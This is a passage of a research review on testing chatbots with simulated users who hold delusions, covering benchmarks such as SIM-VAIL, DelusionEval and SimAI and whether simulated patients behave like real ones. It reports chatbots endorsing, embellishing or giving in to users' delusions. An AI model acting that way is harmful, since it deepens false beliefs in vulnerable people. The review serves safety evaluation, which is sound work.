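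Thirty mental health professionals and trainees compared SimAI with three older simulators. Each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew how to treat, then interviewed all four versions of that patient for 15 minutes each without knowing which simulator was which. SimAI got the highest average ratings on authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and three other questions. It did worse at staying in role (3.87, compared with 4.47 for the best of the others), perhaps because more varied behaviour also looks less consistent. The participants chose the conditions, so these ratings don't measure how well SimAI plays delusional users in particular.

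Li and colleagues then had 42 simulated users hold long conversations with three models, and scored the replies using the risk and safety measures from Lee's study. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, GPT-4o the riskiest, and Gemini 3 Pro in between. Claude Opus 4.5 scored well with both a human actor and a trained simulator. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking was out of date when the paper appeared in November 2026.

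### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can reuse real people's messages instead of inventing a user. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from 18 of the 19 donated chat logs described earlier. They chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

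At each user message, the model being tested receives the real conversation up to that point and writes one reply. A judge model scores the reply, and the researchers then discard it. The next test continues from what the original chatbot wrote, so the user's messages always make sense, but they never respond to the model being tested.

The original chatbots had produced delusional content in 86.2 percent of their replies in the relevant excerpts. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1 percent. Newer and larger models were not always better than older and smaller ones from the same company, and developers have released newer models since.

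About half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement may come from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They deliberately picked moments when the original chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model would tend to do better on a second attempt. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, had a rate of only 50.3 percent on the same test. The test also left out features that may have made the original replies worse, such as memory of earlier conversations.

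Longer histories made GPT-5.4 more likely to produce delusional content, whereas GPT-5.2 Instant had become safer as Lee's history grew. Perhaps Lee's conversation was so extreme by the end that a careful model could easily detect the problem. In real logs, a user's delusions may be scattered among hundreds of messages about other things.

### Who scores the replies?

All these tests except Lee's rely on language models or other software for scoring. For the journal version of SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians rated a sample of the chatbots' replies, and most of them also found the simulated users' messages realistic. Their ratings of concern correlated only moderately, at 0.49 with the judge model's and 0.41 with one another's, so the model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

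A judge's reliability depends on the question. Reese and colleagues found that a panel of three models agreed almost perfectly with people on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (kappa of 0.97), but agreement was only fair on whether a reply embellished the delusion (0.34). This is a serious weakness because chatbots that add new material to a delusion, as with the receipt, may do more harm than those that merely agree.

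Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good reply. In psychosis-bench, a reply that challenges the delusion gets the best score. Reese and colleagues count the same reply as a failure, because the person may respond by looking for more reasons to believe. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers noted that good therapy for psychosis targets distress instead of trying to disprove beliefs.

Each view could be right for some users. A user who weighs contrary evidence normally might benefit from hearing it, while a user with BADE might only feel attacked. A test in which every user reacts the same way can't distinguish these possibilities.

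### Does any test vary how the user reasons?

To study a cognitive trait, researchers would need simulated users who hold the same belief but reason about it differently. None of these tests uses that full design, though several use part of it.

| Test | What differs between users | Do they share a belief? |
|---|---|---|
| psychosis-bench | How openly they state the delusion | Yes, within each pair |
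| Nicholls and colleagues | How much conversation came before | Yes |
| SIM-VAIL | Vulnerability and intention | Only roughly, among users with psychosis |
| *AI Psychosis* | Whose posts the model imitates | No |
| SimAI | Case history, and which connections start out hidden | Yes, between versions of one profile |
| DelusionEval | Everything, since they are different real people | No |

Aquilina and colleagues tested their simulated users both with and without a delusion. They varied the users' backgrounds, recent troubles and delusional themes, but not their reasoning.

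SIM-VAIL comes closest with a simulated user with psychosis who seeks reassurance and avoids any evidence that might disprove the threat. This looks like bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE). Comparing this user with the one who wants the belief confirmed would not isolate that bias, because the two also ask for different things. The reassurance-seeker wants to hear that nobody is watching, which a chatbot can usually say truthfully, so we could learn little from a milder score about how chatbots handle people who discount evidence.

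SimAI could probably support a cleaner comparison in which researchers keep the employee's suspicion the same and weaken only the connection from "the organiser says she forgot to add me" to "maybe I was wrong". So far, Li and colleagues have varied which connections a person reveals, but not how strongly evidence affects that person.

The right design compares simulated users who differ in only one respect. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) does this in a mathematical model with trusting and suspicious users. But those users exchange probabilities and pieces of evidence with the chatbot, while a real chatbot has to respond to words.

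### Two users with one belief

Suppose two simulated users are both 70 percent sure that their colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of lunch. They have the same job and worries, and send the same first message. When the chatbot gives them a reason to doubt the idea, one user gives that reason full weight and the other gives it half.

Researchers could simply tell a language model to ignore contrary evidence, but it might also become ruder or more paranoid, and then they wouldn't know what the chatbot was reacting to. It would be safer to keep the belief outside the language model. Each round could work like this:

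1. A judge model rates how strongly the chatbot's reply counts for or against the belief.
2. A simple program updates the user's confidence, using that user's weight for contrary evidence.
3. A language model that sees the conversation and the new confidence level, but not the weight, writes the next message.

Suppose each reply contains one argument, which at full weight moves the user's log-odds for the belief up or down by 0.4. Over ten replies, a frank chatbot gives seven arguments against the belief and three for it, while an agreeable one gives two against and eight for.

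| User | Confidence after the frank chatbot | Confidence after the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gives contrary evidence full weight | 32% | 96% |
| Gives contrary evidence half weight | 66% | 97% |

The agreeable chatbot makes both users almost certain of the idea, so the trait hardly matters. With the frank chatbot, the user who weighs evidence properly comes to doubt the idea, while the other remains nearly as sure as at the start.

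These results follow from weights that the researchers chose, so such a test can't show that people with BADE are more susceptible. It could show how the chatbot behaves. The table is based on the assumption that the chatbot treats both users alike, but a real one may not. By the tenth message, the user who discounts evidence is still objecting, and the chatbot might hold its position, suggest asking the organiser, or give in. If it gave in more often to this user, it would offer less correction to the person who needs more, and its responses would make BADE more dangerous.

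The result would be more convincing if a second judge, who doesn't know the weights, could estimate each user's confidence from the messages and found no other difference in tone. The test should also include a user whose colleagues really are excluding her and who can describe good evidence of it. Otherwise, a chatbot could score well by disagreeing with every user.

The test would need many more than SIM-VAIL's three conversations per combination. If a chatbot gave in to 20 percent of users who weigh evidence properly and 30 percent of those who discount it, researchers would need about 290 conversations with each kind of user for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They should spread these conversations over several dozen beliefs, since a chatbot might respond well to a belief about office lunches but badly to one about surveillance.

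A cheaper version would use SIM-VAIL's method of changing one message. Researchers would stop a conversation just after the chatbot offers a correction, then continue it once with a user who accepts the correction and once with a user who dismisses it. Repeating this with different kinds of correction would show which ones the chatbot tends to abandon when the user dismisses them. Its developers could then train it to keep to the facts when a user keeps disagreeing, without needing to identify which real users have the trait.

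## Do simulated vulnerable users behave like real ones?

Simulated users differ from real ones in most of the ways researchers have checked. Simulated patients can convince a clinician and still resemble one another far more than real patients do. Simulated users also change their minds differently from people. Nobody appears to have shown that the chatbots that do worst with simulated users are the ones that harm real users. Most of this evidence comes from simulated depressed patients, customers and debaters, so applying it to simulated users with delusions takes some guesswork.

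### What counts as realistic?

A company might want to simulate people like the employee who thinks her colleagues are leaving her out of lunch. The simulation could be realistic in several senses, which researchers call kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What it would mean for the simulated employee |
|---|---|
| Looking realistic | A psychiatrist reads one conversation and believes a patient wrote it |
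| Varying realistically | A hundred simulated employees differ from one another as much as a hundred real ones |
| Updating realistically | Hearing about the forgotten email lowers her suspicion about as much as it would a real person's |
| Predicting harm | The chatbots that make her worse also make real users worse |

A simulator can pass any one of these tests and still fail the next. A hundred copies of one convincing simulated employee would each look realistic, but they wouldn't vary. Giving them different jobs, families and starting suspicions would fix that, yet they might all drop the suspicion at the first objection. Even employees who updated their beliefs correctly would predict harm badly if every test ended after ten messages and the real harm began on the third sleepless night.

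Ranking systems correctly doesn't prove that simulated users are realistic. *AutoSim* (2026) used simulated users to rank search systems and got roughly the official order (an agreement of 0.72, where 1 is identical). A language model that judged the same search results without simulating a user did about as well (0.79).

Researchers mostly check whether simulated users look realistic. Aquilina and colleagues had two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rate single messages, out of context, for distress and delusional content. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play its users after five in-house experts rated six models for realism. These checks are worth doing, but a rater who sees one message at a time can't notice when many simulated users are nearly identical. Some researchers use a language model as the rater instead,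 but Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026) warn in *PatientHub* that its realism ratings can even be the reverse of experts' ratings.

### The average patient

*The Average Patient* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that simulated patients vary too little. In the study, 17 language models filled in psychiatric questionnaires as patients. The main questionnaire was the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Each model received one line stating how severe the patient's depression was. The researchers compared the model's answers with those of real people who had the same total score, drawn from a survey of 41,714 American adults.

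Matching the totals matters because people can reach the same score in different ways. Suppose two people each score 15 by having five symptoms nearly every day and no others, but have only one of those symptoms in common. The differences between their answers, added up question by question, total 24. Two simulated patients who each have all nine symptoms at level 1 or 2 might also score 15, but differ by only 2.

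By this measure, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients with the same total, depending on the model and the questionnaire. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5 percent of questions, compared with 10 to 15 percent for real people. At least 99 percent of the simulated patients had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, while about half of real people with the same totals did.

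Perhaps anyone who pretends to be ill would answer "not at all" less often than people who really are ill. The researchers checked this with data from a study of post-traumatic symptoms in students. Some had really been injured, while 39 uninjured students could earn a tuition discount by faking an injury. The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, a difference that could be due to chance. For models playing an injured student, the figure was at most 0.37. Although the group of fakers was small, the models differed from it by a wide margin.

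The researchers' explanation is the average-patient hypothesis, which holds that a model answers each question at the level typical of the named condition and severity. For moderate depression, that level is 2, so the predicted total is

9 questions × 2 = 18

The models' median total for moderate depression was 17, above the official range of 10 to 14. For severe depression, the hypothesis predicts 27, and the median was 25. It fits mild depression less well (9 predicted, 12 observed). The hypothesis also implies that models will leave out atypical symptoms, and they did. On a questionnaire about bodily complaints, 21 percent of simulated patients reported fainting, compared with 76 percent of real people with the same total scores.

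Giving the models more information helped, but not enough. The table shows the median across seven models on the PHQ-9.

| What the model received | Variation, as a share of real people's |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
| The same, plus a biography | 23% |
| The same line, plus a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| Patient descriptions from two published simulators | 39–41% |
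| A target total, plus five real people's answers | 48% |

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering did not solve the problem, and none of the 52 set-ups tested got above 57 percent. The best remedy was to give the model a real person's answers and ask it only to put them into words in an interview, instead of letting it invent the symptoms. This restored half to two thirds of the variation.

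The lack of variation can distort tests of other AI systems. The researchers built an agent that interviewed simulated patients and rated their depression. It placed 42 to 61 percent of patients based on real symptom profiles in the right severity range, but only 20 to 26 percent of those based on a severity label. The patients based on a label also had nearly every symptom, so an agent that marked every symptom as present would have done as well as one that interviewed them. With real profiles, the interviewing agent judged 96 to 98 percent of symptoms correctly, while marking every symptom as present would have scored 81 percent.

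None of the questionnaires measures delusion-proneness. They cover depression, anxiety, general distress, bodily complaints, obsessions, trauma and eating disorders. If the pattern carries over to the PDI, a model playing a delusion-prone person will report suspecting a conspiracy, getting messages from the television and feeling chosen by God, all at once. Real users seem more varied, since few of the people in the donated chat logs felt watched. Researchers could easily check whether the pattern carries over, since they have collected people's answers to the PDI for decades.

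### Too talkative and too cooperative

Simulated patients also behave differently from real ones in conversation. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play depressed patients, using two simulation methods. On average, the human patients wrote 18 words per message, and the simulated ones wrote 64 to 319. Most simulated patients had moved on from describing their problems by about the third message, and their mood improved soon after. More than 40 percent of the human patients were still describing their problems at the sixteenth message.

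Twenty mental health professionals judged which of two simulated conversations was more realistic, and their choices matched PSI-Bench's ranking 92 percent of the time. The pairs came from simulators that were well apart in that ranking. However, the human patients used for comparison were actors and crowd workers, because real therapy conversations are private, so a simulator could match them perfectly and still not behave like a depressed person.

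*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives each of a simulated patient's memories a trust threshold to make the patient less cooperative. The patient mentions poor sleep early on, but talks about a childhood rejection only after the therapist has earned enough trust. A simulated user with delusions may need something similar, since some people hide such beliefs from anyone they distrust.

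The same problems occur outside mental health. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 64 percent of the time with people and up to 78 percent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were politer and gave more of the necessary details at once. Zhou and colleagues then wrote a prompt to correct these differences. It made some behaviours more human, but the simulator's overall realism score fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

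Results can also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that one agent's success rate rose from 67 to 76 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer. The gap between success rates with simulated and real customers was also wider for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, at about 20 points compared with 12.

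Cooperative simulated users give in too easily, which mostly makes a chatbot look better than it is. Tests of delusions often avoid this by telling the simulated user to keep pushing, as SIM-VAIL does, but then the user can't give in at all.

### Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 391 people in the UK about basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then simulated every participant individually. The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the comments by persuasiveness were unrelated to the real participants' rankings.

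The models did best when they were given each person's real starting opinion. When it had to be inferred from the person's age, personality and other details, the final opinions they produced differed clearly from people's. This is a problem for long conversations because any error in one round becomes the starting point for the next, an effect Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift".

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, measured people's beliefs after every message while GPT-5 argued against their views. About half barely changed their views, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

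The researchers compared two kinds of simulated user. In the first, a language model played the person. In the second, a separate program tracked the person's beliefs and the language model only wrote the messages, much like the two-user test proposed in the previous section. A language model acting as judge gave the second kind 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, about the same as real people (80) and well above the first kind (65). But when the researchers compared both kinds with real people who had similar starting beliefs, their average errors in matching what people did were almost identical (0.143 and 0.145).

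The two kinds of simulated user also differed in which persuaders worked on them. A simple program that only repeated "this proposition is true" or "this proposition is false" ranked second of six persuaders against the plain language model and last against the version with tracked beliefs. Real people probably wouldn't find this program persuasive, though nobody tried it on them.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real chatbot conversations to compare how often real and simulated users disagree with a chatbot. Real users pushed back in 20.5 percent of replies after the chatbot challenged them and 8.2 percent after it agreed with them. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases, but three other simulators came close to real users.

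Huang also compared how simulated and real users responded when the chatbot challenged them, which matters more for delusions. The GPT-based simulator disputed 21 percent of correct challenges and 49 percent of wrong ones, while real users disputed 19 and 24 percent. A language model that has learned a fact may not reliably simulate a user who keeps disputing it, as people with delusions often do.

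### Would a hasty simulated user be a stereotype?

To study jumping to conclusions (JTC), a researcher might tell a language model to play the employee as someone "prone to jump to conclusions". The model could write, "I KNEW it! They all hate me!" A real person who decides too fast might calmly write, "Nobody was at their desk at noon, so I guess I wasn't invited." A chatbot might handle the first message carefully because it sounds distressed, but agree with the second. The test would then measure how the chatbot responds to a stereotype, and the chatbot would look safer than it is.

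There is some evidence that models act out labels in this way. In the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, people's agreeableness had no noticeable effect on how much they changed their opinions, but it did predict the opinion changes in two of the six models' simulations of them. This seems to reflect an assumption that agreeable people are easier to sway.

The stereotype may be especially strong here because language models have presumably learned from decades of papers linking delusions to hasty decisions. Newer evidence has weakened that link.

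Instructions for simulated users can also combine a symptom with a strategy for drawing out bad replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* instructs SIM-VAIL's simulated user with psychosis to describe coincidences "in a way that invites the AI to treat them as meaningful". This is a sensible way to test a chatbot, but a real person who notices coincidences may only be asking it about something unrelated, such as a train time. *AI Psychosis* describes its simulated users as stress tests, not faithful copies of real people.

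*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models were harder to persuade when instructed to judge a person from the outside than when instructed to play that person. A researcher could therefore make a simulated user look more or less susceptible by changing only the instruction, without changing any of the user's traits.

No study appears to have given a language model the beads task while it played a delusion-prone person. The closest is *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), in which a model plays a judge who hears evidence and decides whether to convict. The paper compares giving the model an equation for biased updating with giving it a persona description. The equation specifies how biased the judge should be, instead of relying on how the model portrays a biased person.

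Stereotyped users also make a study seem larger than it is. If a test has n conversations, with m conversations per character, and r measures how similar a chatbot's scores are within one character, then

number of independent conversations = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, three hundred conversations with one character provide about as much information as 3 independent ones, whereas ten conversations with each of 30 characters provide about as much as 81. This assumes that the 30 characters really differ, which the results on simulated patients give reason to doubt.

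### When the user and the chatbot are the same model

When the same model plays both the user and the chatbot being tested, as happened in SIM-VAIL, the results could be biased in either direction. The simulated user might be unusually responsive to its own model's arguments and calm down, which would make the chatbot look good. Or the two might develop a strange idea together because each one's messages resemble what the other would write.

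There is little direct evidence about which happens. Seshadri and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent had steadier success rates with GPT-4o customers than with Claude Sonnet 3.7 customers, but they ran each pairing only three times. Researchers could test every chatbot with users played by models from several companies. If each chatbot does best with users played by its own company's models, the bias will be easy to see. Researchers would still have to check each simulator separately, since two GPT-based ones behaved differently in Huang's study.

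### Users who never leave, sleep or ask a friend

Most simulated users keep talking until the test stops. *PatientHub* compared several simulated patients, only one of which could end a session. When the researchers paired that patient with a deliberately dismissive therapist, it left after about 5 of the 15 turns on average. The others stayed for all 15 turns, which few real patients would do.

A real user who dislikes being contradicted can switch to a different chatbot. Suppose a frank chatbot loses 10 percent of its remaining users after each reply. After ten replies, 35 percent (0.9^10) remain. A simulation in which everyone stays would count ten good replies for every user, even though most would have left before the tenth and perhaps found a chatbot that agreed with them.

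Simulated users don't get tired either. Sleep loss recurs in the case reports, but a ten-turn test is too short to produce it. A researcher can tell the model that it is 4 a.m. and that the user hasn't slept for two days, and the model will write like a tired person. But that text reflects how the model portrays sleep loss, so it isn't evidence of how sleep loss affects belief.

Real users may also talk to a sister, a colleague or a doctor between conversations with the chatbot. Researchers could add these talks to a simulation, but they would need data from real people to know how much such a talk changes a delusional belief. Without those data, the result would depend on the size of the effect they assumed.

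### How to validate a simulator

Researchers could start by giving simulated users the tasks that people have already done, including the PDI, the beads task and the short stories that test for a bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE). A good simulator of the general population should reproduce people's weak results as well as their strong ones. The correlation between PDI scores and the number of beads requested should be between −0.1 and zero. A correlation of −0.6 would mean that the simulated users were copying the textbook description of delusion-prone people. The beads task is probably in the models' training data, so the researchers should disguise it with a new story.

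The next step is to compare simulated users' changes in belief with those in chat logs that real users agreed to share. Researchers would cut off a logged conversation partway, have the simulated user write the next message, and compare it with what the person wrote. They could check whether the simulated user and the person each repeated the belief, softened it, argued or left. The logs also provide measurements for the simulation to match, such as how quickly a chatbot's influence on a user's messages fades.

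No simulator will predict a person perfectly, so Moore, Goodman and colleagues suggest comparing its errors with how much real people differ from one another. Researchers should also test the simulator on people whose logs they did not use to build it.

The existing logs are not enough to test whether simulated vulnerable users behave like real ones. Researchers would also need logs from heavy users who came to no harm, including some who agreed to rate how convinced they were during their conversations.

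The last step is to test the same chatbots with simulated users, experts in character and real logs, and see whether all three methods rank them alike. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

*AutoSim* reports a tau of only 0.33 among the six most closely matched search systems in one year, which means that 10 of the 15 pairs were in the official order. A simulator may therefore separate good chatbots from bad ones without being able to rank similar ones.

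The comparisons available for delusions are too small to settle much. The study with "Lee" had also tested the three chatbots that Li and colleagues tested with SimAI. Both studies found the same chatbot safest, but with only three chatbots, that would happen by chance a third of the time. The riskiest was GPT-4o with SimAI's users but Gemini 3 Pro, by a small margin, with Lee. As Moore and colleagues point out, tests of delusions before DelusionEval used no real conversations between users and chatbots, so there is little else to compare.

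Checking the rankings doesn't have to be very expensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend running every test with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard cases.

But even if the three methods agreed perfectly, that would only be evidence about the chatbots' replies. Researchers could test the link to harm with the experiment suggested earlier, which switches some heavy users to a less sycophantic version. If the version that did better in simulation also left people less convinced of false ideas, the simulator would have predicted an effect on real users.

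### What simulated users are good for now

Simulated users are already useful for finding bad replies. If a chatbot tells a simulated user to stop taking an antipsychotic, the reply is a failure whether or not the user is realistic, as long as a real person could have sent the same messages. Developers can also use simulated users to check whether a new version is much worse than the last one, and can search thousands of simulated conversations for problems that clinicians then check.

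Researchers could improve these tests today by basing each simulated user on a real person's symptoms, using models from several companies, letting the simulated users leave, and reporting results for each simulator separately. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) adds that they should check individual conversations as well as averages. If half the simulated users sound natural but wander off the subject, and the other half stay on it but sound like machines, the averages may look fine even though no single conversation is usable.

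Researchers can't yet use simulated users to estimate how many real people a chatbot will harm, or to tell whether people with a particular trait are more susceptible. Training a chatbot to talk simulated users out of delusions is also risky, because some of these users give up a belief when simply told it is false. The chatbot might learn just to repeat that the user is wrong.
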